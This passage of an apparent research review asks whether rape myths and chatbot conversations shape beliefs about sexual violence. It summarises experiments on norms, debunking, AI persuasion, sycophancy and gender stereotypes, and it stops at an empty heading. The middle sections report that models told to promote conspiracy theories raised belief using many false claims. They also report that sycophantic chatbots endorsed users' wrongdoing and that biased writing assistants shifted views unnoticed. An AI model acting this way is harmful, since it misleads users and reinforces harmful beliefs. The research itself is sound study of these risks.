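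The finding about recognising assault has another possible explanation. "They end up kissing" implies that Alice kissed John back, so it does more than soften the description. Some participants may have concluded that the events were different, which is a reasonable inference that doesn't depend on believing a rape myth. Participants also chose their own version by picking the number 1 or 2. They didn't know what the numbers meant, but people who pick 1 could differ from people who pick 2 in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

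Even so, the result matters for chatbots that summarise or rewrite accounts of assault. If a woman writes that a man kissed her after she had said no, and a chatbot summarises this as "things became physical", the summary contains no explicit rape myth but leaves out who did what.

### Whether myths fill the gaps

If a myth works as a schema, it should have most influence where a case leaves room for interpretation. The Hungarian survey described earlier fits this, since myth acceptance predicted blame better when the woman had not fought back. Morlat and colleagues' results fit less well. Participants with high myth acceptance were less likely than those with low acceptance to recognise the assault that involved physical force (5.69 against 6.32), although that should have been the clearer case. The two groups did not differ significantly on the story with alcohol.

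Both findings are correlations, but researchers can also run experiments that bring existing beliefs to mind. In experiments from 1998 and 2005, Gerd Bohner and others gave men two questionnaires, one on rape myths and one on their willingness to rape, and varied the order. The men's answers to the two were more closely linked when they answered the one on myths first. This suggests that men draw on their beliefs about rape when they consider what they would do, especially when they have just thought about those beliefs. Men who had just agreed with a myth might also have wanted to look consistent.

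Studies have repeatedly found that people who already accept rape myths judge cases differently, which is good evidence for schemas. It is much less certain whether a single text can give someone a new schema that they then apply to the next case. The experiments on the Bryant articles, the mock trials and the wording of the story didn't test this, because each participant judged only the case that the text was about.

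### What other people seem to believe

Telling men what other men believe has produced more consistent effects. In two experiments from 2006, Bohner and others gave students made-up figures for how far other students accepted rape myths. Men who saw high figures then reported more willingness to rape than men who saw low ones.

Bohner, Pina and colleagues (2010) extended this work in *Using social norms to reduce men's rape proclivity* by assigning 90 British male students to three groups. One group read that most British male students reject rape myths, another read the same about Greek male students, and the third read nothing on the subject. A pilot study had shown that British students expected Greek students to be less sympathetic to victims.

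The men then filled in the short Illinois scale and read five scenes in which a man forces sex on a woman he knows. After each scene they rated whether they would have done the same and how much they would have enjoyed getting their way. The researchers averaged these ratings into a willingness score from 1 to 5.

| What the men read | Myth acceptance (1–7) | Willingness to rape (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
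| Nothing | 3.32 | 2.25 |
| British students reject myths | 2.48 | 1.62 |
| Greek students reject myths | 2.05 | 1.63 |

Together, the two groups who read a paragraph scored lower than the men who read nothing, with a d of about 1.2 for myth acceptance and 1.0 for willingness. These are very large effects for one paragraph. The Greek version lowered myth acceptance more than the British one did, which Bohner and colleagues suggest may be because it was more surprising. It did not lower willingness more than the British version did.

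The paragraph reported a norm but also directly contradicted the myths, stating for example that no woman is responsible for her rape. A fairer comparison group would have read the same statements without learning that other students agreed with them. The men may also have been reluctant to admit to other views right after reading the paragraph. None of them voiced suspicion about the study, but someone can believe the cover story and still give the answer that seems socially acceptable.

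The second experiment, with 204 German male students, avoids the first of these problems. The men answered the myth questionnaire on a computer, which then showed each answer next to an invented average for either male students or pensioners. For each man, this average was either always lower or always higher than his own answer, except on some unrelated filler questions. The feedback again affected willingness. The biggest reduction came from hearing that pensioners reject rape myths, which the students had not expected.

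*Perceived Rape Myth Acceptance of Others Predicts Rape Proclivity* considers another possible explanation, called anchoring, in which seeing numbers could pull a man's later ratings up or down without changing how he thinks. Anchoring can't explain the British results, because the paragraph used there contained no ratings.

Norms may affect some men more than others. In *Young Men's Likelihood Ratings to Be Sexually Aggressive*, male students briefly read or heard about norms that either accepted or rejected sexual coercion. Among those told of norms that accepted it, the men more inclined to see sexual intentions in women had higher odds of rating themselves likely to use coercion.

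The norm has the strongest experimental support of the ways in which a myth could influence people. The best evidence is for reductions, because the British experiment compared low norms with no information and did not test high ones. Experiments that compare only high with low figures can't show whether the high figures made men more willing, the low figures made them less willing, or both.

The experiments also relied on what men said they might do in an imagined scene. Such answers correlate moderately with men's reports of having coerced someone in the past, but no experiment measured whether the feedback changed what men did.

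### Replacing a myth with a fact

Most attempts to reduce myth acceptance work by correcting the myths. Reddy, Campbell and Morczek (2020), in *Exploring the Impact of Informal Rape Myth Education in a Nonstudent Sample*, tested a ten-minute video that presented common myths and then debunked them with research and statistics. They recruited 137 adults online, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Immediately afterwards, myth acceptance had fallen among those who watched the debunking video. *Changes in Certitude, Adherence, and Attitude* reports that their scores were also lower than the control group's.

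Avcı and Arı (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Awareness-Raising Efforts and Rape Myths*, used a much shorter video, an animation of 2 minutes and 21 seconds. Their participants were 101 students in Istanbul, 88 of them women. Each student read one of three versions of a story in which a man forces a colleague, Ayşe, into his car and assaults her. In one version she dresses modestly and doesn't drink, in another she wears revealing clothes and sometimes drinks, and the third doesn't mention her clothes or drinking.

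The students then completed a scale of attitudes to rape victims, on which a lower score means a more favourable attitude. A week later they read the story again, watched the video and repeated the scale. The median score fell from 35 to 32. The improvement was statistically significant for both versions that described Ayşe's way of life but not for the neutral one (p = 0.06). It was also significant among women but not among men, though with only 13 men the experiment could easily have missed a change.

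Everyone watched the video, so there was no control group. Scores might have fallen because the students were answering the same questions a second time, or because they could tell what the video was for. Avcı and Arı measured myth acceptance only once, before the video, so their result is about attitudes to victims and doesn't show whether the students stopped believing any myth.

Contrary to what one would expect from rape myths, attitudes before the video were no worse among students who had read about the Ayşe who drinks and wears revealing clothes than among those who had read about the modest Ayşe. The group that read about the modest Ayşe had less favourable attitudes than the group that read the neutral story.

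More elaborate programmes have a modest average effect. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault* reviews programmes that teach students to step in when they see a risk of assault. In five randomised studies, these programmes reduced myth acceptance immediately afterwards by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.57). The average effect was 0.65 in the two studies without random assignment, which is a reason to be cautious about results like the Turkish ones.

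Some programmes have had little or no effect. *Sex Trafficking Myth Reduction* (2025), which tested education about a related set of myths, notes that people who already hardly accept the myths have little room to improve. Researchers are still testing this approach with rape myths, including in *Reducing Rape Myth Acceptance Through Educational Debunking* (2026), which examined an intervention that gives people debunking information.

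It is less certain that the facts themselves change people's answers. A video that debunks myths also signals that decent people reject them, and this norm may be responsible instead. To separate the two, researchers would need to check whether viewers had learned the facts and whether those who learned most changed their answers most. The mock trials came closer to testing a fact on its own, and giving the students the true rate of false allegations did not change their verdicts. *Predicting Bystander Intention to Intervene* quotes an earlier judgement that factual information against the myths "does not appear sufficient for lasting change".

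Defensiveness may be part of the reason. Huppin and Malamuth (2020) tested whether self-affirmation, in which people reflect on something they value about themselves, makes women less biased when they take in messages about consent. Self-affirmation was linked to lower support for rape myths, except among women who already accepted few of them. If this holds up, how a correction makes people feel about themselves could matter as much as its content. Unlike a video, a chatbot can adjust its wording to the person it is answering.

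### One case and rape in general

The experiments on the Bryant articles, the mock trials and the wording of a story measured judgements about a single case, so they provide little evidence about standing beliefs. Someone can decide that Bryant's accuser lied and still think few women lie about rape. Bohner and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues, and the headlines experiment measured more general attitudes, but only in the same session as the exposure.

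Few studies include a follow-up, which can show a larger or smaller effect than the first measurement. In the study of sex trafficking myths, the benefit emerged only over time, as people who had received the education kept their supportive attitudes while the control group came to blame victims more. *NETfacts* offers some evidence that a change in rape myth acceptance can last. In communities affected by organised violence, myth acceptance fell more where community meetings were held alongside trauma therapy than where therapy was offered alone, and the difference was still significant six months later. But community meetings, unlike a paragraph read alone, can change what neighbours say to each other long after the meetings end.

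The samples also limit what the experiments can show. Most participants were students. The experiments on norms tested men, but in the experiments on the Bryant articles, the mock trials, the wording of a story and the Turkish video, most participants were women, who tend to accept fewer myths than men. The harm reported in the headlines experiment was among men. A mostly female sample could therefore underestimate how much a myth affects the people most inclined to believe it.

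## How conversations with chatbots change beliefs

The experiments in the last section gave everyone in a group the same article, video or paragraph. A chatbot can instead respond to each person's own reasons for a belief. Researchers have tested whether such conversations change minds, mostly about conspiracy theories and politics.

### The standard experiment

Participants first rate a belief, usually from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Researchers then randomly assign each participant to talk with a chatbot about either that belief or an unrelated topic. Participants rate the belief again after the conversation, and some researchers collect another rating days or months later.

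The unrelated conversation matters because ratings can change by chance. Researchers often include only people who rate a belief above 50. Some of them will have given a first rating that was unusually high for them, and would give a lower one a few minutes later anyway. If belief falls by 17 points after a conversation about it and by 1 point after a conversation about something else, the effect is 16 points.

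*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known example. In its experiments, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence for them to rate. The model then received their reasons and an instruction to persuade them out of the belief. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The comparison group talked to the model about American healthcare, cats and dogs, or firefighters.

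In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the comparison group, a difference of 16.8 points (d = 1.15). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). These are large effects for a few minutes' conversation, but most people did not give up their theory. Only 27% of those who discussed it in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale.

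Belief had not measurably risen again ten days or two months later. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the difference would still have been 12.7 points. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

### Prejudice and recent events

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test because believers often tie them to religion, ethnicity or ideology. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory. Some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to debunk the theory, and the rest were in one of two control groups. Debunking substantially reduced belief in the theory. It also made people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews more favourable towards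 them.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a chatbot could reduce belief in conspiracy theories that were only days old. They recruited 472 people after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, all of whom held conspiratorial views about the event. In both experiments, a debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did (d = 0.38 and 0.37).

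The evidence on whether this effect lasted is mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. In the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later, though belief in conspiracies in general was about 3 points lower.

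In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tried to increase support for transgender rights through conversations with GPT-4o. They assigned 2,877 American adults either to a conversation of about six exchanges or to no conversation. They instructed the model to persuade people with arguments that matched each person's answers to a questionnaire on moral values. For someone who valued authority, for example, it might cite medical organisations.

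The table shows the differences between the groups, adjusted for dropout and earlier attitudes. The researchers measured warmth on a scale from 0 to 100 and each of the other two outcomes as the average of answers to several questions.

| Outcome | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 | 0.04 |
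| Agreement with statements supporting rights | 0.09 | 0.09 |

None of the differences after a week was statistically significant. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains diminished, which fits the first two rows. In the third, the estimate did not change but became less certain because more than half the participants dropped out between the two surveys.

Dropout in the first session was also uneven, with 12.2% of the people assigned to the chatbot leaving early, compared with 1.5% of the others. People who disliked the topic may have been the most likely to leave, and the researchers could adjust only for characteristics they had measured. The immediate gains may also partly reflect a demand effect, since the chatbot's arguments for transgender rights made the expected answers obvious.

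### Arguing for a false belief

In these experiments the chatbot argued against conspiracy theories and prejudice. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also tested a chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. The great majority of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

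| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, most of the models could spread a false belief about as well as they could correct one. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and lowered belief by 14 points. No comparison group had an unrelated conversation, but earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups.

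Arguing against a false theory was in some ways more effective than arguing for it. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said whether they would share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant, so people may come to believe something without being willing to say it in public.

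Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made the misleading conversations less persuasive, partly because it sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief by selecting facts that were true but misleading. A chatbot could similarly describe a few real cases of false accusation and leave out how rare they are to argue that women often lie about rape.

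Each misled participant then had a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. The correction was ethically necessary, but people misled by a chatbot at home don't get one, and nobody knows whether the participants' false beliefs would have lasted without it.

### Suggestions while writing

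A model can also influence people while it helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts moved towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether people convicted of serious crimes should vote. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

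The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text, which suggests that people are partly persuaded by what they write. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Scientific American reports a shift even among participants who used none of the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memories for ideas and began judging and extending the ideas on the screen. This could also help explain the shift, since they may never think of opposing arguments.

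These results matter for people who ask a chatbot to help write a message about an assault, because they may not think of this as asking for an opinion.

### Facts fitted to the person

Costello and his co-authors think chatbots change beliefs mainly by supplying facts that address a person's particular reasons for a belief. In the mock trials described earlier, a statistic about false allegations did not change verdicts, but nobody had asked the students what made them doubt the accuser.

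Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. In the study of the two shootings, Costello and colleagues gave a third group a list of the known facts. The conversation lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list did, so the facts alone did not produce the full effect. In the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found no fall in belief among the few people who had named a conspiracy that really happened. If charm or persistence had changed people's minds, the conversations might have weakened true beliefs as well.

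A chatbot can change beliefs with very few facts. When people discussed theories about the shooting at Trump with a model, almost nothing was known about the gunman, and the model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often recommended caution, asked questions and pointed people to credible sources. Chatbots can also change beliefs with false claims, and few people can check a dozen claims during a conversation. When Costello and colleagues told newer models to promote conspiracies, 41% of the checked claims from Claude Opus 4.6 were false, as were 82% from Grok 4 and 89% from Gemini 3 Pro. All three models considerably increased belief in the conspiracies.

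### Who seems to be speaking

People might accept correction from a chatbot because it seems neutral, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another belief that experts reject. All of them talked with GPT-4o, but some were told that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracies and 5 for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference.

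The label could only matter if people believed it. In later comments, 45% of the "expert" group clearly wrote as if they had talked to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result for COVID-19 conspiracy theories in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 6 points more among those who thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the AI label to reduce belief more. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

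The size of this difference is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Sceptical people may be harder to persuade in general, so removing them from only one group could have exaggerated the advantage of the human label. Those excluded did not differ significantly in initial belief, age or education, which makes such exaggeration less likely but doesn't rule it out. In both studies, people who knew they were talking to an AI still changed their minds.

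### Agreement with the user

The chatbots discussed so far were mostly meant to change people's views, whereas a sycophantic chatbot affirms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, which treated the user's behaviour as justified, or a version that did not. After eight rounds, people who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Its answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that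 person's point of view.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two versions only with each other, as some of the experiments on norms did, so part of the difference may have arisen because the other version made people doubt themselves.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. It compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that challenged users and a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

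In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, users did not blame the other person in a conflict more after a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. This is the sycophancy result closest to victim blame, and it counts against the simplest version of the worry, that sycophantic chatbots make users blame the other person more. But the conflicts were not sexual assaults, and a person can feel more justified without blaming the other person more.

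### Repetition

Most of these experiments involved a single conversation, while some people talk to a chatbot every day. In the three-week experiment, participants talked to their chatbot every other day. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but their certainty stayed about the same or fell slightly. However, the chatbot did not remember earlier conversations, and one that did might have had a different effect.

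A biased program can have more influence in a task with many quick judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. Each time, they saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the trials where the algorithm disagreed, and the interaction increased their bias. Judging faces is very different from forming a view about consent, and neither study tested the effect of a chatbot repeating the same false claim to someone for weeks.

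### What warnings achieve

Warnings can make chatbots less persuasive on political questions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a warning that developers or others can prompt chatbots to persuade and that the answers may be selective. The warning reduced the change in views by 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue made no detectable difference.

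Warning people that a chatbot is biased can also make it less effective at correcting false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink national wealth. Telling participants that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%. Participants who received this warning also wrote more and argued back more. A similar warning could make someone less willing to accept a chatbot's correction of a rape myth.

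Warnings have worked less well against sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people a sycophantic chatbot with one of three banners or none. A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users who were wrong made people trust it less, but did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to make amends.

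These two warnings may still have a small benefit. The confidence intervals for their effect on how right people felt they were included reductions of up to about d = 0.2, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers chose in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

Warnings about biased writing assistants also failed, whether people read them before or after writing. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

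The difference may arise because people can resist an argument once they see it as an attempt to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand's model argued against the views of everyone who already leaned clearly to one side. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user, so there is no opposing argument to resist, and users of the writing assistants mostly did not notice any bias. No experiment has compared these situations directly. If this explanation is right, a warning would help least when a chatbot agrees with an excuse that the user already half believes.

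### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Researchers usually tell the model which side to take because this makes an effect easier to detect. If a chatbot moved half its users up by 5 points and the other half down by 5, the average change would be zero even though everyone's views had shifted. Experiments with such instructions also show what a company or a propagandist could achieve on purpose. But someone who asks a chatbot whether what happened on a drunken night was rape is normally using a model that nobody has told to argue for either answer.

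*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. In the study, 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with one of six models that were not told to persuade, or talked about travel. The policy discussions changed views, but less than in earlier research in which models were told to persuade. About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

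The average changes tended to go in the same direction as in earlier projects where citizens discussed the same proposals with each other and with experts, which is reassuring for these subjects. The six models also had similar effects, but that similarity may not extend to sexual violence, since the audits found that models differ in how much their answers blame victims.

Sycophancy may be the main way that ordinary chatbots reinforce harmful beliefs without anyone intending it. Cheng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to take the user's side, but checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. They also tested 11 models without that instruction, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models' replies described the writer as not at fault in 51% of cases.

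## Chatbot experiments on gender attitudes and sexual violence

As of 6 December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read chatbot answers that repeat or correct rape myths, then measured their acceptance of those myths or how much they blamed a victim. The fifth premise, that chatbots change beliefs about sexual violence in particular, therefore has no direct test. Audits such as *Reproduced by the Machine* record what models write, but nobody seems to have tested how those answers affect readers' views.

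Some experiments come close to testing whether chatbots influence belief in rape myths. In some of these, people talked to a chatbot about feminism or received a chatbot's claim about women, and researchers measured their attitudes to gender. In others, researchers used chatbots to teach students about consent, to let people practise stepping in when someone is being harmed, or to help young women recognise an abusive partner. How much these experiments show about rape myths depends mainly on what the researchers measured.

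### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

The experiment most like ordinary chatbot use is about a political opinion. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 adults in the United Kingdom to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). The average answer was 4.7 (standard deviation 2.7). Participants answered the question again at the end.

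In between, most of them talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. For one group, the instructions named the topic but assigned the model no position. For the other two, they said that the model supported one of the two positions and should maintain it "if tenable". None of the instructions told the model to persuade anyone. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

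In this table, a negative shift is a move towards "not far enough".

| | No position | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 164 | 151 | 137 |
| Shift compared with the control group, in points | −0.37 | −0.96 | +0.38 |
| Conversations in which the model introduced new evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Conversations in which it addressed the user's initial reasons | 74% | 85% | 52% |
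| Conversations with sycophancy | 98% | 87% | 87% |

All three shifts were statistically significant. They were small to moderate, at about 0.14, 0.36 and 0.14 standard deviations of the first answers. The first shift matters most here because the chatbot moved people, on average, in one direction without being instructed to argue for a side.

The "too far" result is weaker than the 0.38-point difference suggests. The averages for the whole sample imply that the control group moved about 0.2 points towards "not far enough" without talking to a chatbot. If so, people who talked to the "too far" model rose only about 0.2 points from where they started, and the rest of the difference comes from the control group's shift.

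### Why one side was more persuasive

When the model supported "not far enough", it nearly always offered evidence and usually addressed the user's reasons, whether or not the user agreed with it. When it supported "too far", it hedged in 89% of conversations (56–66% in the other two groups) and changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55% (21–27% in the others). It addressed the reasons of 92% of users who agreed that feminism had gone too far, but only 25% of those who disagreed.

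People who initially disagreed with the "not far enough" model also moved more. For each point closer to "too far" that a person started, the shift was about a quarter of a point larger. Some of this is expected, since someone who already answers 0 can't move any lower. With the "too far" model, people who initially disagreed did not clearly move more than those who agreed.

Frantzi and colleagues think that GPT-4o's training made it lean towards "not far enough", so it argued better for that position than against it. The shift in the group with no assigned position fits this explanation. But they acknowledge that there may instead be fewer good and widely accepted arguments for "too far". The words "if tenable" also allowed the model to concede when it could not defend its position, and people may be reluctant to tell researchers that they have turned against feminism.

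If the first explanation is right and applies to rape myths, a model tuned to reject the myths would be better at correcting them than defending them. That would be encouraging, but the conspiracy experiments give reason to doubt it. When researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people, it raised belief in mostly false theories nearly as much as it lowered it. A model's leanings may come through under a mild instruction to hold a position but not under a strong instruction to persuade.

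Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the model's tactics. It agreed with a human coder about 90% of the time, but the test covered only 19 of the 452 conversations. The figures for tactics are therefore less reliable than those for opinion shifts, and they don't show that any particular tactic caused a shift.

### What the result on sycophancy means

Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change (an estimate of −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25). This is weak evidence against the worry that flattering chatbots harden people's views, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The data are compatible with a difference of about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the shift produced by the model with no position.

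Frantzi and colleagues also tested the more relevant possibility, that sycophancy strengthened the views people already had. If it did, those who thought feminism had gone too far should have moved further toward that view, and those who thought the opposite should have moved further away from it. The researchers found no significant sign of this, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

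Their definition of sycophancy also differs from the one that matters most for rape myths. It covers praise, softened disagreement and failure to press a challenge, so a conversation could count as sycophantic even if the model disagreed with the user throughout. The sycophantic chatbot in the experiments on personal conflicts described earlier instead told users that they had behaved well. If a man describes pressuring his girlfriend into sex, a chatbot might praise his honesty and then tell him gently that she had not consented, or it might tell him he had done nothing wrong. Results for the first kind of answer can't establish the effects of the second.

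On scales from 0 to 10, users in sycophantic conversations rated the model's arguments 2.7 points closer to their own beliefs and the conversation 1.7 points more persuasive. But ratings of persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the three groups, although the opinion shifts did. People seem to be poor judges of how much a chatbot has influenced them, so asking users whether a chatbot changed their minds about rape would be a bad substitute for measuring their beliefs before and after the conversation.

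### From feminism to rape myths

The question about feminism does not directly measure acceptance of rape myths. Someone who thinks feminism has gone too far because of hiring quotas may still believe that no woman is to blame for being raped, and a supporter of equal pay may suspect that many accusers lie.

However, the two subjects are probably related. PsyPost's *Exposure to anti-feminist conspiracy theories intensifies rape myth acceptance among sexist individuals* describes research by Daniel Jolley and others in which the link between belief in conspiracy theories about feminists and rape myth acceptance depended on hostile sexism (open antagonism towards women). A conversation about feminism might therefore matter more for sexist users than the average shift suggests. But a conspiracy theory about feminists is much more extreme than the opinion that feminism has gone too far.

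The effect on rape myths might be small even under generous assumptions. Suppose that answers to the feminism question had a correlation of 0.5 with myth acceptance, and that this link were entirely causal, so that changing the answers changed myth acceptance. The "too far" conversation, with an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, would then raise myth acceptance by 0.07 standard deviations, and the "not far enough" conversation would lower it by 0.18. An experiment with 150 people in each group would probably be too small to detect either effect. The real link is unlikely to be entirely causal, which would make the effects smaller still. A conversation about rape itself could have a larger effect because it would address the beliefs directly.

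The opinion shifts have other limits. Participants answered the second question immediately, and it asked them to answer "given your conversation", which could encourage them to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect). Frantzi and colleagues also note that a person who already disliked feminism may have felt freer to admit it after talking to a model that agreed. About 29% of those who passed the first attention check are missing from the analysis, mostly because they dropped out, often before any conversation. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and newer models may lean differently.

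### A stereotype from a lifelike chatbot

A second line of research measures belief in the stereotype that men are better than women at mathematics. A specific claim about women like this is closer in form to a rape myth. *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment with 990 people in which women believed the stereotype more when the chatbot appeared to be typing its answer. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reported two experiments with 2,065 people and narrowed the finding to conservative women.

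The fullest account, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, covers four experiments with 2,774 American adults. Politically conservative women rated a stereotype about mathematics in a chatbot's response as more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. Neither liberal women nor conservative men showed this effect. The last experiment used a different gender stereotype, one that liberals are more inclined to believe, and found an indirect effect on liberal women.

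"Indirect" here means that the lifelike features made the chatbot seem more trustworthy and more like something with a mind, and people who saw it that way tended to find the stereotype more accurate. A statistical analysis can detect an indirect effect even if the lifelike and plain chatbots produce similar beliefs on average. The link between these perceptions and belief in the stereotype is also only a correlation, because the researchers could vary how the chatbot looked but not how much people trusted it. The result for liberal women is therefore weaker than the one for conservative women.

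*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* tentatively attributes its results to a combination of identity threat and politics. A woman who reads a negative claim about women may feel that her identity is under threat, and her politics may already incline her to believe some such claims more than others. This could explain why conservative men were unaffected, since the claim does not threaten them, and why liberal women responded to a different stereotype.

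An effect that is significant among conservative women but not among liberal women doesn't by itself show that the two groups respond differently, because the result for liberal women may have just missed significance. The finding also narrowed over time, from women in general to conservative women. That may be a real refinement, since Williams-Ceci and colleagues preregistered the two experiments they reported in 2026, recording their plans in advance.

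Comparing a lifelike chatbot with a plain one does not show the direction of the change, a limit shared by the experiments on norms that compared only high with low figures. The plain version may have made women more sceptical than they were before.

These experiments come closer to rape myths than the one on feminism because a chatbot stated a sexist claim and researchers measured whether people believed it. "Women lie about rape" is also a negative generalisation about women that some women accept. But a belief about mathematical ability doesn't excuse violence or blame anyone, and a woman who has been assaulted has far more at stake in what she believes about rape. The experiments suggest that a rape myth might be more convincing from a companion app's character, which is designed to seem human, than in a plain search summary, at least to people already inclined to believe it. This is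 far from certain, because experiments that told people they were talking to a human have had mixed results, as the last section described.

### An agreeable female voice

Chatbots might also influence attitudes to women without making any claims about women. Some critics argue that eager-to-please assistants with female voices teach users to expect women to be compliant. If so, this would matter for rape myths about men's entitlement to sex. *Designed to Please* (Feuer, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, tested the idea by having 202 people plan a trip with a male or female voice assistant that was either very sycophantic or less so.

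Neither difference affected how far people endorsed gender stereotypes, whether Feuer used an explicit measure or an implicit one, which tries to capture associations people may not report. Sycophancy had no significant effect on anything she measured, including trust. With about 100 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or larger.

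Feuer concludes that one short interaction is unlikely to reinforce stereotypes, which seems right for large effects. But the critics were arguing about years of repetition, and booking a holiday gives a user little reason to think about women and obedience. A role-play in which a female character gives in after refusing would be a much stronger test.

### Consent training by chatbot

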